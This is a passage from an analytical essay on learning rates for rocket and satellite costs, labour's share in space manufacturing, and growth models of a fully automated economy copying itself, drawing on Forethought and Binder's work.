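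None of these figures comes from satellites built by the thousand. For large constellations, Brown and Anderson use Linda Argote and Dennis Epple's 1990 survey of more than 100 manufacturing processes. The most common learning rate was about 19%, but rates ranged from 46% down to minus 8%, the last for a Lockheed airliner that became more expensive as production went on. The learning rate greatly affects the cost of a long production run. In Brown and Anderson's example of a 500-satellite constellation, the programme costs $5.6 billion at a 20% learning rate, $8.7 billion at 15% and $24.7 billion at 5%.

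*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026), the largest study of launch costs, covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025. In 2024 dollars, the average cost per kilogram of capacity to low orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,868. That is a fall of 21% for each doubling of the cumulative payload capacity launched, slightly faster than for solar panels, according to the study's figures.

Within a single family of rockets, however, the cost fell by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% after the Cold War. Most of the overall fall in the past three decades came from customers moving to cheaper rockets, and before 1995 all of it did, because costs within families were rising. If a factory made thousands of copies of one rocket, its costs should therefore fall by closer to 8% than 21% per doubling, since reaching 21% requires someone to keep designing better rockets.

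*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a Google study of data centres in orbit, estimates that SpaceX's launch prices fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it had launched. The estimate covers rockets from the small Falcon 1 to Falcon Heavy, and ranges from 18% to 24% depending on the starting point and price source. Much of the fall came in two steps, when Falcon 9 and then Falcon Heavy were introduced, so the curve is based on very few independent observations.

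Launches since Falcon Heavy's introduction offer a rough test of the study's projection, which starts from that point at about $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched. SpaceX launched around 5,000 tonnes from 2023 through 2025 alone, so a 20% learning rate would put the price below $800 per kilogram by the end of 2025. Yet the study's figure for a current Falcon 9 launch is $3,600 per kilogram.

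### Why the rates are doubtful

SpaceX's costs may have followed the curve even though its prices did not. The Google study cites estimates that SpaceX keeps up to 75% of the price as margin, and a 75% margin would leave a cost of $900 per kilogram on Falcon 9. With a smaller margin, the cost would be well above the curve.

Prices can even move the opposite way from costs. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, which had no American rival for large government launches until SpaceX qualified. Su and colleagues find that the average price rose by about a third, from $8,200 per kilogram of capacity in 2002–2006 to $11,000 in 2007–2016, in 2010 dollars. Over the same period the rockets' recent launch experience grew more than fivefold, which should have cut costs by a third if each doubling cut them by 15%. When SpaceX later undercut the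 alliance by 40% on an Air Force contract, the alliance lowered its prices by as much as a third, a drop that competition explains better than learning does.

NASA's launch prices have risen too. According to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025), *Counting Stars and Costs* (Kim, 2024) found that the price per kilogram rose 2.8% a year after inflation across 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024, and averaged $152,000. That average is about 40 times Terzi and Nicoli's average for 2025. Part of the gap arises because Kim divides by the mass of the spacecraft, while Terzi and Nicoli divide by the most the rocket could carry. The main American rockets could lift 13 tonnes on average, but the average American payload to low orbit weighed 5 tonnes. NASA's missions also have unusual destinations and strict reliability requirements.

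Reuse makes it unclear whether to count flights or boosters as the units in an experience curve. Only about 110 of SpaceX's first 650 or so orbital launches used a new booster. If the cost of a flight had fallen by 80% since the first one, the learning rate would be 16% per doubling of flights but 21% per doubling of boosters.

Reuse can also cut costs without any extra production. The Google study estimates that Starship would cost about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX threw it away after each flight, and under $15 if every part flew 100 times. At a 15% learning rate, a fall that large would otherwise take 21 doublings, or two million times as much cumulative output. But a company can switch from expendable to reusable rockets only once, and propellant sets a floor of about $8 per kilogram. So a learning rate that includes the gain from reuse is a poor guide to later cost declines.

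Costs may instead fall with time, whatever the volume of production. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, fitted both this pattern and the experience curve to the working lives of probes sent to other worlds, and the errors were almost the same size. They also cite Devendra Sahal's 1979 result that the two patterns give identical predictions if output grows exponentially. When cumulative output X grows as e^(gt), a cost proportional to X^(−b) falls as e^(−bgt), which is a decline at a constant percentage rate over time.

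Terzi and Nicoli find that cumulative payload explains 79% of the variation in launch costs and time alone explains 74%. The difference is too small to show which one drives costs, but the two explanations would give very different results after automation. On the time trend, costs fall 2.9% a year, so they would take 24 years to halve however much industry built. On the output trend, costs would halve in under three years if cumulative payload doubled annually.

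Research spending further complicates the estimates. Terzi and Nicoli leave development costs out of their figures, so savings that required years of engineering look like a free result of launching more. Su and colleagues cite development costs of about $6 billion for United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket and $10 billion for Starship. If engineering is the real cause of the savings, rockets would become cheaper as AI did more of that work, even if production did not rise.

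Slow growth in output can also inflate a learning rate. Terzi and Nicoli get 44% per doubling for the years after the Cold War, when the mass launched each year was flat for decades, so the cumulative total doubled slowly. Spreading 35 years of cost savings over two or three doublings makes the savings per doubling look very large.

Their forecast of $300 per kilogram in 2040 uses an even steeper rate, fitted to the years since 2010. They assume that payload grows 13.3% a year and so doubles 2.7 times by 2040, which means the cost would have to fall by about 60% per doubling. At the long-run rate of 21% per doubling, the same growth would lower the cost only to about $2,000 per kilogram.

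For large production runs, 15% still seems a reasonable central assumption, with 5–8% for copying one design and a little over 20% if designs keep improving. Rates of 40% or more were probably due largely to SpaceX's arrival, and so would probably not continue for many doublings.

### From a learning rate to accelerating growth

Some growth models use the learning rate only to lower costs. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) applies a 25% rate to industry on the Moon. A common figure for industry is 20%, but the paper calls 25% conservative, arguing that a new industry has more to learn and that robots will need less human control. The evidence from rockets and satellites makes 25% look optimistic. After ten doublings, a 25% rate gives costs three and a half times lower than a 15% rate does.

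Forethought goes further and lets falling costs speed up growth. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so their Forethought note on the industrial explosion uses data from other industries, mostly from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). The note lists k, the number of times production must double for cost to halve. The last column converts k to a learning rate, 1 − 2^(−1/k).

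| Sector | Doublings of production to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

Forethought infers from these figures that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates of 13–50%. A learning rate of 15% means 4.3 doublings, near the slow end of that range. The 6–8% rates found within rocket families mean eight to eleven doublings, well outside the range.

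The evidence for the fast end is weak. The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that did not publish its data. The rows for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research it takes to raise productivity rather than how costs fall with production. Using their results here assumes that research grows in step with output, which might be true after AGI but would need to be argued separately.

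The acceleration follows from a short calculation. Suppose automated industry puts all its output into copying itself, and each doubling reduces the work needed for a copy to a fraction p of what it was. The next doubling then takes p times as long as the one before. If the first takes T, all of them together take

T + pT + p²T + … = T / (1 − p)

Since 1 − p is the learning rate, the total is the first doubling time divided by the learning rate. If the first doubling takes one year, roughly Forethought's estimate, and the learning rate is 15%, the total is 6.7 years.

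An equation for continuous growth gives the same limit. If X is the number of machines, X₀ the starting number and λ₀ the initial growth rate, then

dX/dt = λ₀ X (X/X₀)^b

X(t) = X₀ (1 − bλ₀t)^(−1/b)

and X becomes infinite at t = 1/(bλ₀). For a first doubling of one year at 15%, λ₀ is 0.64 per year, which again gives 6.7 years. No real industry can become infinite, so a shortage of energy or materials, or a limit on how fast machines can work, would have to slow the growth before then.

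| Learning rate | Ten doublings | Thirty doublings | Limit for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 30 years | none |
| 5% | 8.0 years | 15.7 years | 20 years |
| 8% | 7.1 years | 11.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 15% | 5.4 years | 6.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 21% | 4.3 years | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

The learning rate matters much more in long projections. Raising it from 5% to 21% cuts the time for a thousandfold increase by a little under half and the time for a billionfold increase by more than two-thirds. The later doublings at the higher rates are also hard to believe, since at 15% the thirtieth doubling takes about three days.

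The calculation treats the machines in use as all the machines ever built, but much of what industry has made has worn out. If the total ever built were three times the number in use, the first doubling of the stock would raise cumulative output by only a third. At 15%, the limit would then rise from 6.7 years to about 8.

### Whether cheaper also means faster

A lower cost speeds up copying only if it comes from existing machines doing less work to make each new one. Lower profit margins and wages don't reduce that work, and wages would no longer be a cost once machines did all the work. The learning rates above come from prices and accounting costs that include both margins and wages.

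Costs and production times sometimes fall together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Leaner Launchers* describes how the US Air Force and its contractors lowered launch costs in the 1990s while cutting some processing times by more than half. Speed can also improve without lower prices. SpaceX was launching far more often in 2025 than in 2020, but its price per kilogram was still far above the 20% curve.

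Different kinds of equipment may also have different learning rates, a problem Forethought acknowledges. Suppose robots make up half the cost of new capacity and have a learning rate of 15%, while buildings, mines and power plants make up the rest and have a rate of 5%. After ten doublings, industry would be growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start, compared with five times as fast if the rate were 15% for everything. Buildings, mines and power plants would by then make up three-quarters of the cost, so further progress in robotics would help less and less.

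Some delays may not shrink at all, such as the time concrete takes to harden or a ship takes to deliver ore. If three months of the first year-long doubling were fixed and learning shortened only the other nine, ten doublings would take 6.5 years instead of 5.4, and thirty would take 12.5 instead of 6.6. The total time would no longer have a limit of 6.7 years, because every doubling would take at least three months. This seems the most serious weakness in the calculation, since even a small fixed delay eventually makes up most of each doubling time.

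Automation might weaken learning. Brown and Anderson note that cost estimators usually expect less learning on automated lines, because most savings come from workers getting better at their jobs, while a machine repeats the same motions every time. They add that people can reprogram machines to cut costs, and that machine learning may overturn this rule. AI that kept redesigning its own production lines would be an exception to it.

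### Whether superintelligent AI would learn more from each unit

A reader of Forethought's note objected that AI far more capable than people should need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would learn more from each experiment and robot it built. One of the note's authors replied that this would bring a single large gain but leave the learning rate unchanged. If AI learned ten times as much from each unit, each new robot would teach it as much as ten would have before, and costs would still fall by the same percentage per doubling.

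In the 15% example, a tenfold gain of this kind would shorten the limit from 6.7 years to about 4.4, assuming the first doubling still took a year. Raising the learning rate to 30% instead would shorten it to 3.3 years.

The author's main argument against a permanently higher learning rate was that it would require AI's advantage over people to keep growing. AI might learn ten times as much per unit at first and over a thousand times as much later, with no obvious reason for the increase. The reader replied that the advantage would grow this way if people reached a plateau and AI didn't. For example, ten-year-olds running a robot factory might never get the price below a very high level, however many robots they built. The reader added that modern engineers can design a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures.

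The author accepted that people might reach a ceiling before AI did, but thought AI would then be continuing along the same curve, not following a steeper one. The author also allowed that superintelligent AI might invent ways of developing technology that are as far ahead of ours as the scientific method is of trial and error, and perhaps learn 10,000 times as much from each unit. That would shorten the limit in the 15% example to about 1.7 years. If the gain came gradually, it would look like a steeper curve while it lasted.

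The exchange includes no measurements, and experience curves can't provide them because their data come from factories run by people. The rope bridge example suggests that knowledge of physics can replace some production experience. But it replaces less when engineers can't predict how a design will fail, and in those cases even a very capable AI would have to build rockets and test them.

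## Labour in rocket and satellite manufacturing

People still do much of the work of building rockets and satellites, so machines that did it for less would lower costs even if nobody found a better production method. The saving depends on labour's share of the cost, which is roughly a quarter to a third counting only the manufacturer's own staff, and about half including its suppliers' labour.

### Payrolls and purchased parts

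American industry statistics combine space vehicles with guided missiles. Mewayz lists the figures below, which appear to come from the Census Bureau, on three pages: *Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Manufacturing*, *Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Propulsion Unit and Propulsion Unit Parts Manufacturing*, and *Other Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Parts and Auxiliary Equipment Manufacturing*.

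| American industry | Employees | Payroll | Receipts | Payroll share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and space vehicles | 36,107 | $5.23 billion | $19.49 billion | 27% | $145,000 |
| Their engines and engine parts | 36,373 | $4.59 billion | $19.88 billion | 23% | $126,000 |
| Other parts | 6,951 | $0.75 billion | $2.49 billion | 30% | $108,000 |
| Total | 79,431 | $10.57 billion | $41.86 billion | 25% | $133,000 |

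Payroll excludes employers' pension and health insurance contributions. If those contributions add a quarter to wages, labour's share rises from 25% to about 32%. The figures also omit establishments that mainly do research, as well as most satellite factories, which Ask Kodiak's *Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Manufacturing* places under broadcasting and wireless equipment.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, covers space more broadly. New Space Economy's *Space Manufacturing Measurement and the Hidden Output of the Space Economy* (2026) cites its estimate that private employers paid $57.9 billion in compensation for 373,000 space jobs in 2023. The OECD puts those industries' output at $192.4 billion and their value added, which is output minus purchases from other firms, at $106.9 billion. Compensation was therefore 30% of output and 54% of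 value added. This is only a rough guide to hardware, because the accounts also include satellite television, navigation equipment and even planetariums, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *What is the U.S. space economy?*

Purchased parts contain human work too. Purchases made up 44% of output in the OECD figures. If suppliers also spend 30% of their revenue on staff and 44% on purchases, and their own suppliers do the same, the total labour share is

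30% + 13% + 6% + … = 30% / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 54%

The same method gives 45–57% for the missile and rocket industries, depending on whether benefits are included. 50% is therefore a reasonable central estimate, though suppliers of metal or computer chips may use less labour than this.

SpaceX's prospectus provides a partial check. It reports over 22,000 full-time employees in March 2026. At $155,000 each, the average in the national space accounts, they would cost $3.4 billion a year. SpaceX spent about $16.6 billion outside its AI business in 2025, counting capital expenditure and operating costs before depreciation, so its own staff would account for about a fifth of that spending. This estimate is rough because the headcount includes AI staff and SpaceX may pay more than the average. Share-based pay alone made up 11% of the costs of its Space segment, which covers rockets and spacecraft.

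Revenue per employee would be a worse measure. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, or about $850,000 per employee, but three-fifths of it came from the Starlink business. SpaceX also records no revenue when it launches its own satellites.

### Factory work, engineering and testing

Labour in this industry includes engineers, inspectors, test crews and managers as well as assembly workers. Average pay is a third higher at firms that build whole vehicles than at firms that make miscellaneous parts, which is weak evidence that the vehicle builders employ a larger share of engineers and managers.

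Research and development made up about $3.0 billion of the $4.75 billion in costs at SpaceX's Space segment in 2025, judging by the changes that SpaceX reports. Much of rocket research consists of building and flying vehicles rather than engineering at a desk. Research spending rose by $1.17 billion that year, mainly because of Starship. Production costs accounted for $779 million of the rise, launch costs for $218 million and engineering for $185 million.

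AI could take over desk work before robots can take over factory work. Suppose labour makes up half the cost of a satellite, with factory work accounting for 20% of the total cost, engineering for 15%, testing and quality control for 10% and management for 5%. If AI did the engineering and management for 8% of what people cost, the satellite would be 18% cheaper. If robots then did the remaining work, also for 8% of what people cost, the total saving would be 46%.

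The split between engineering and factory work also depends on how many units share a design. SpaceX has invested more than $15 billion in Starship, which is more than $150 million per vehicle if it builds 100 and more than $1.5 million if it builds 10,000. Reducing engineering costs therefore matters most for spacecraft built in small numbers, with factory costs mattering more as production runs get longer.

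### How much cheaper hardware would become

Let s be labour's share of the present cost and r the cost of machine labour as a fraction of the human labour it replaces. If all other costs stay the same, the new unit cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

c = 1 − s + sr

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.08, the cost falls to 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54 of its old level, so each dollar buys 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85, times as much hardware. The table gives this multiple for other values.

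| Labour share | Machine labour at 30% of human cost | At 8% | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.54 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.72 | 2.23 | 2.50 |

The 25% row shows roughly what a rocket builder would gain if it automated but its suppliers did not. Once the cost of machine labour has fallen to 8%, further reductions add little, because materials, equipment and profit make up most of the remaining cost.

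Those other costs may change. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Later, automated mines and factories might make materials and equipment cheaper than the labour saving alone would make them. A launch company with few rivals might also keep the savings as profit, so its customers would see little change in price.

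A 1.85-fold gain would still be large by recent standards. Early estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024) show that the space economy's real output fell by 0.9% a year from 2017 to 2022, while private space employment fell by 1.9% a year. This suggests that output per worker grew by about 1% a year. At that rate, a 1.85-fold gain would take about 60 years. The comparison is rough because the output figure includes government and the decline of satellite television affects both figures.

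### Growth without a limit on workers

The saving from cheap labour happens only once. A 1.85-fold gain is 0.9 doublings, so if output doubled every three years, it would reach a given target less than three years sooner. Experience curves can lower costs further.

Removing the limit on trained workers would help production keep doubling. If output per worker stayed the same, ten doublings of American missile and rocket production would require 81 million employees, about half the country's workforce, and suppliers would need tens of millions more. Robots avoid this limit because factories can build them alongside the rockets.

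If a rocket industry's trained workforce grows at a continuous rate of 0.10 per year and output per worker grows at 0.05, total output grows at 0.15 per year and is 4.5 times as high after ten years. The one-time gain from cheap labour, with the same budget, raises this to 8.3 times. If automation instead let the industry grow at 0.59 per year, Binder's lower estimate for a fully automated economy, output would be 365 times as high after ten years. If the industry did not grow at all for the first four of those years, output would still be 34 times as high.

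### What machines already do

Machines already place components on circuit boards, weld propellant tanks and print metal engine parts. People still do much of the fitting, wiring and inspection, especially when a factory builds few units or often changes the design.

Production volume helps explain the difference. SpaceX's satellite factory in Redmond, Washington, made about ten satellites a day from December 2025 to April 2026. Its factory in Bastrop, Texas, makes tens of thousands of Starlink customer kits a day, and the average production cost per kit has fallen by 59% since 2022. A machine designed for one task is easier to justify when it repeats that task thousands of times a day. Binder notes that older industrial robots were very expensive to program because engineers had to specify every motion in advance. Robots that could see and reason would need less programming, so automation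 could be worthwhile for smaller production runs.

Some of the labour saving comes from simpler designs. SpaceX says it questions requirements, removes unnecessary parts and steps, then simplifies and speeds up what remains before automating it. The latest version of its Raptor engine has simpler plumbing and no separate heat shield, so there is less to assemble.

### Steps that cheap labour does not shorten

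Some steps take time because of physics or law, however cheap the labour is.

| Step | What sets the time | How output could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Curing carbon-fibre parts | Chemical reactions in the resin | More ovens, faster-curing resins |
| Heat-treating metal | How quickly the alloy's structure changes | More furnaces, different alloys |
| Vibration tests | Mostly set-up, since the shaking itself is short | More test rigs, robots to do the set-up |
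| Vacuum tests | How slowly hardware heats and cools without air | More chambers, testing only a sample |
| Engine firings | Minutes of burning, plus set-up and inspection | More stands, faster set-up |
| Launch licences | Legal procedures and reviewers' time | Approvals that cover many flights, AI reviewers |

A slow step does not have to limit yearly output, because many units can go through it at once. If each satellite spent a week being tested in its own vacuum chamber, a factory making 70 satellites a week would need 70 chambers, or 140 to make twice as many. Cheap labour would not shorten the test, but automated industry could build the extra chambers. Their cost belongs in the part of the formula that labour savings do not change.

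Like other fixed delays, the wait matters more as growth speeds up. A week is 2% of a one-year doubling time but almost a quarter of a one-month doubling time.

The number of test stands may limit engine testing more than the length of each firing does. A Starship and its booster together have 39 engines, so building 240 pairs a year, the top of Forethought's fast range for Starship production, would require 9,360 engines. SpaceX has 15 test stands at its engine site in McGregor, Texas. If every stand could test these engines and each engine needed one firing, each stand would have to complete about 1.7 firings a day. The burns last only minutes, so robots that mounted and inspected engines quickly could let each stand test many more of them.

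Licensing could be harder to speed up. According to SpaceX, the Federal Aviation Administration generally grants licences launch by launch, and changes to a vehicle, site or flight path can require new approval. SpaceX wants to send about a million tonnes a year to orbit, which would take 10,000 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. If each flight needed its own licence, regulators would have to make about 27 decisions a day. AI could prepare and check the paperwork, but only governments can change the rules on safety and environmental review.

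### Whether a few human tasks would cap growth

A few essential tasks that only people can do could limit total production. If robots built a thousand times as many satellites but human inspectors still had to approve each one, finished satellites would pile up waiting for inspection. Economists describe a related effect called cost disease, in which work that is hard to automate becomes expensive relative to goods that machines make cheaply.

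Leaving a twentieth of the labour to people would at first have little effect on cost. If labour is half the cost of manufacturing and machine labour costs 8% as much as human labour, full automation would cut costs by a factor of 1.85, compared with 1.78 if a twentieth of the labour were left to people. But if those people became scarce enough for their pay to rise tenfold, the factor would fall to 1.27.

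The limit on growth is more serious, even if displaced workers take over the remaining tasks, as Binder argues they can. If people still do a fraction u of the work and all the workers move to that work, output can grow by a factor of 1/u before more workers are needed. Binder's figure of one task in twenty allows 4.3 doublings, and one in a hundred allows 6.6. Ten doublings require people to do no more than about a thousandth of the work.

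Binder also expects people to automate the remaining tasks before reaching the limit. On the slow-start path in Binder's transition model, twentyfold growth would take about nine years. That seems long enough to train many inspectors and technicians, and perhaps to automate much of what they do. It may not be enough for skills that take a decade to acquire, or for tasks that the law reserves for people.

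The space hardware industry could grow further than the whole economy before reaching such a limit, because its workforce is small. About 4,000 people do a twentieth of the work in the American missile and rocket industries. After ten doublings of output, that work would require 4 million people, between 2% and 3% of the country's workforce, not counting suppliers. Those workers would be harder to recruit if every industry were expanding at once.

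Moving workers would do nothing for tasks limited by time, because extra people cannot make resin cure faster.

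## How fast an automated economy could copy itself with present methods

Once factories can build their own workers, growth depends on how long existing equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment. A rough estimate uses only the value of the equipment and the value of what it makes in a year. A more careful estimate tracks the purchases of several hundred industries. Both give a doubling time of about one year if all output goes into growth, and closer to two years if people consume half of it.

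### Two simple estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, start from American manufacturing, whose buildings and equipment are worth about twice the value that manufacturers add in a year. If machines did all the work, none of that value would go to wages, and two years of it would buy a second set of factories. The note's table inverts its ratios and labels dollar figures as billions when they appear to be trillions. Neither error affects the estimate, because capital divided by yearly value added still comes to about two years.

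Two years is too long for a doubling time, however, because manufacturers would add equipment continuously and the early additions would help to make the later ones. If K is the capital stock, then

dK/dt = K / 2

so the growth rate is 0.5 per year and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. Wear pulls the other way. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, growth falls to 0.4 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

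The second estimate compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the value of its work, using figures from Part 1 of Binder's series. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at $30 an hour does about $263,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If making robots required only other robots, their number would double in about four weeks. But it also requires metal, electricity and factory buildings, which take much longer to repay their cost, and the price of robot work would fall as robots became common. This estimate is therefore best read as evidence that robots themselves would not limit growth.

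After adjustments, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take about one year. Shortening it from 1.4 years to one requires about 40% more output from each dollar of equipment, which longer working hours could supply. In Binder's model, running plants around the clock instead of at present hours raises the growth rate by almost exactly 40%. But manufacturing is an easy case. An economy that copies itself must also copy its power plants, which need far more capital for each dollar of yearly output.

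### What the tables record

Every five years the Census Bureau asks American businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into input-output tables. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. This is encouraging, but an automated economy would differ from today's much more than the American economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

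Binder combines the purchases of 398 sectors with accounts of the buildings and machines each industry holds and of how fast they wear out. Roads, water systems and public power plants also belong in the calculation because private industry depends on them. They raise total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Everything the economy makes then has to go to one of three uses if people consume nothing:

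x = Ax + Dx + λBx

Here x lists each sector's yearly output. Ax is what other producers use up, such as the steel in a car, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. B is the capital each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, so λBx is the new capital needed for every sector to grow at the rate λ. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest λ that satisfies such an equation with no sector's output below zero. This von Neumann growth rate is the fastest the economy can steadily grow if it reinvests all its output. The calculation also gives the mix of sectors needed to grow that fast.

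### An economy with two sectors

Suppose an economy consists of a workshop and a steelworks, both run by identical machines that never wear out. Each workshop machine builds one new machine a year, using one load of steel. Each steelworks machine makes half a load of steel a year.

With 300 machines, growth is fastest when 100 are in the workshop and 200 are in the steelworks. The steelworks then makes 100 loads of steel a year, which the workshop turns into 100 machines, so the stock grows at 100/300, or 0.33 per year, and doubles every 2.1 years. With 150 machines in each place, the steelworks would make only 75 loads, half the workshop would stand idle, and growth would drop to 0.25 per year. With 50 in the workshop and 250 in the steelworks, steel would pile up unused and growth would drop to 0.17 per year.

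In general, if a yearly output of one machine ties up m machines in the workshop and s machines in the steelworks, the growth rate is

λ = 1 / (m + s)

In the example, m is 1 and s is 2. Doubling the workshop's productivity cuts m to 0.5 and raises growth from 0.33 to 0.40. Doubling the steelworks' productivity instead cuts s to 1 and raises growth to 0.50. A sector's effect on growth depends on how much of the total capital it uses, so even an indispensable product can have little effect if its makers need little equipment.

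The real economy also has the wrong mix of industries for the fastest growth, which would require construction to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Changing the mix would take several years, so the rates below apply after that build-up.

### Replacing workers with robots and computers

Binder finds that the American economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 per year if labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours. The rate would be 0.85 per year if plants were staffed day and night but still stopped for maintenance, which the Census Bureau calls emergency production.

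The model adds two industries to supply the robots and computers that automation needs. One builds robot bodies, and each $30,000 body replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. At $70,000 per worker, each dollar of yearly wages for physical work is replaced by about ten cents' worth of robot. The other industry runs data centres for the AI that controls the robots and does the office work.

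The amount of computing needed is much less certain. Binder uses the median estimate from a 2020 study by Joe Carlsmith, in which matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second. At that level, one server with eight AI chips could replace 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, or about five cents per dollar of the yearly wages it replaces. On these figures it would pay for itself in two and a half weeks, although Binder says about one week.

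Making robots and running data centres together take up about 2% of output, so including them lowers growth at emergency hours only from 0.85 to 0.788 per year, a doubling time of ten and a half months. This is Binder's central case.

### What slows it down

Each row of the table changes the central case in one respect. All the growth rates come from Binder.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
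|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plants run all 168 hours of the week with no stops | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mining and drilling need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Mining and drilling need ten times the equipment | 0.32 | 26 months |
| All energy from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All energy from solar panels with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

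Binder writes in the AI Frontiers essay that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not affect growth significantly. The table shows growth falling by more than 40%. The economy would still double in a year and a half, so the general conclusion holds, but the slowdown is far from negligible. The uncertainty is also larger than a factor of ten. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude, and Binder grants, in a reply to a reader, that computing a thousand times as expensive could be a strong drag on growth. Binder expects such a drag to pass quickly, because the cost of running AI at any given level of ability keeps falling.

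Depletion matters mainly for oil and gas. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, while the same change in oil and gas would cut it to 0.41. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and by Binder's estimate there isn't enough left to build an economy five times as large as today's. An economy on this path would have to switch to other energy sources well before its third doubling.

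The switch slows growth because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more capital up front than the plants they replace. Solar panels alone would allow growth of 0.68 per year at 2030 costs, and adding four hours of battery storage lowers this to 0.45. Even that is somewhat too high, because four hours of storage would not run a factory through the night. Factories could instead run only in daylight, but their machines would then be idle much of the time.

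Binder's estimates for metals cover an economy up to ten times the present size, which is 3.3 doublings. Projections of space hardware often need ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. If the capital stock grew a thousandfold with the same copper content, it would need about 150 times all the copper that geologists think exists in usable deposits. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and can replace copper in most wiring, though the wiring would be somewhat bulkier, so the shortage would probably not stop growth. But the later doublings would have to use different materials from those in the 2017 tables.

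### Construction lags

The calculation so far leaves out the delay between making a machine and putting it to work. Most factories take one or two years to build, and their steel and concrete produce nothing until construction ends. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months. The average lag between installing materials and starting production is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials at the start and some just before the end.

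A one-sector model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (Binder, 2026) shows how lags work. Let K(t) be the stock of working equipment, a the new equipment that each unit of it turns out per year after replacing wear, and L the lag. Then

K′(t) = a K(t − L)

The equipment that starts work today is whatever the machines of L years ago produced, and there were fewer machines then. Substituting steady growth, K = e^(λt), gives

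λ = a e^(−λL)

λ = W(aL) / L

W is the Lambert function, and W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x. For example, W(1) is 0.567, because 0.567 × e^0.567 = 1. When x is small, W(x) is nearly equal to x, so λ is nearly a and the lag hardly matters. When x is large, W(x) grows slowly, somewhat like a logarithm. Doubling x from 40 to 80 raises W(x) only from 2.7 to 3.2.

After allowing for costlier mining and energy, Binder's growth rate is 0.70 per year. Binder assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Each makes up about half of all capital, so the average lag is 0.29 years. This single equation then gives W(0.70 × 0.29) / 0.29 = 0.59 per year, the same as the full model with 400 sectors.

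The next table compares two ways to speed up growth, doubling the productivity of the machines and halving the lag.

| Output per unit of capital per year (a) | Lag (L) | Doubling time | With a doubled | With L halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 months | 12.3 months | 7.0 months | 11.4 months |
| 0.8 | 2 years | 22 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 2 years | 10.4 months | 8.1 months | 6.9 months |
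| 20 | 2 years | 6.2 months | 5.2 months | 3.8 months |

In the last row, each machine can make the equivalent of itself in less than three weeks, but the economy takes six months to double because everything it makes waits two years before starting work. Doubling productivity raises the growth rate by 19%, and halving the lag raises it by 64%.

For small changes, shortening the lag by 1% raises growth λL times as much as improving productivity by 1% does. At Binder's 0.59 per year, λL is about 0.17, so a 1% improvement in productivity raises growth roughly six times as much as a 1% cut in the lag. In the last row λL is 2.7, so cutting the lag raises growth 2.7 times as much as the same percentage improvement in productivity. For doubling times of a few months or less, construction and commissioning times therefore matter more than the output of the machines.

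### Consumption

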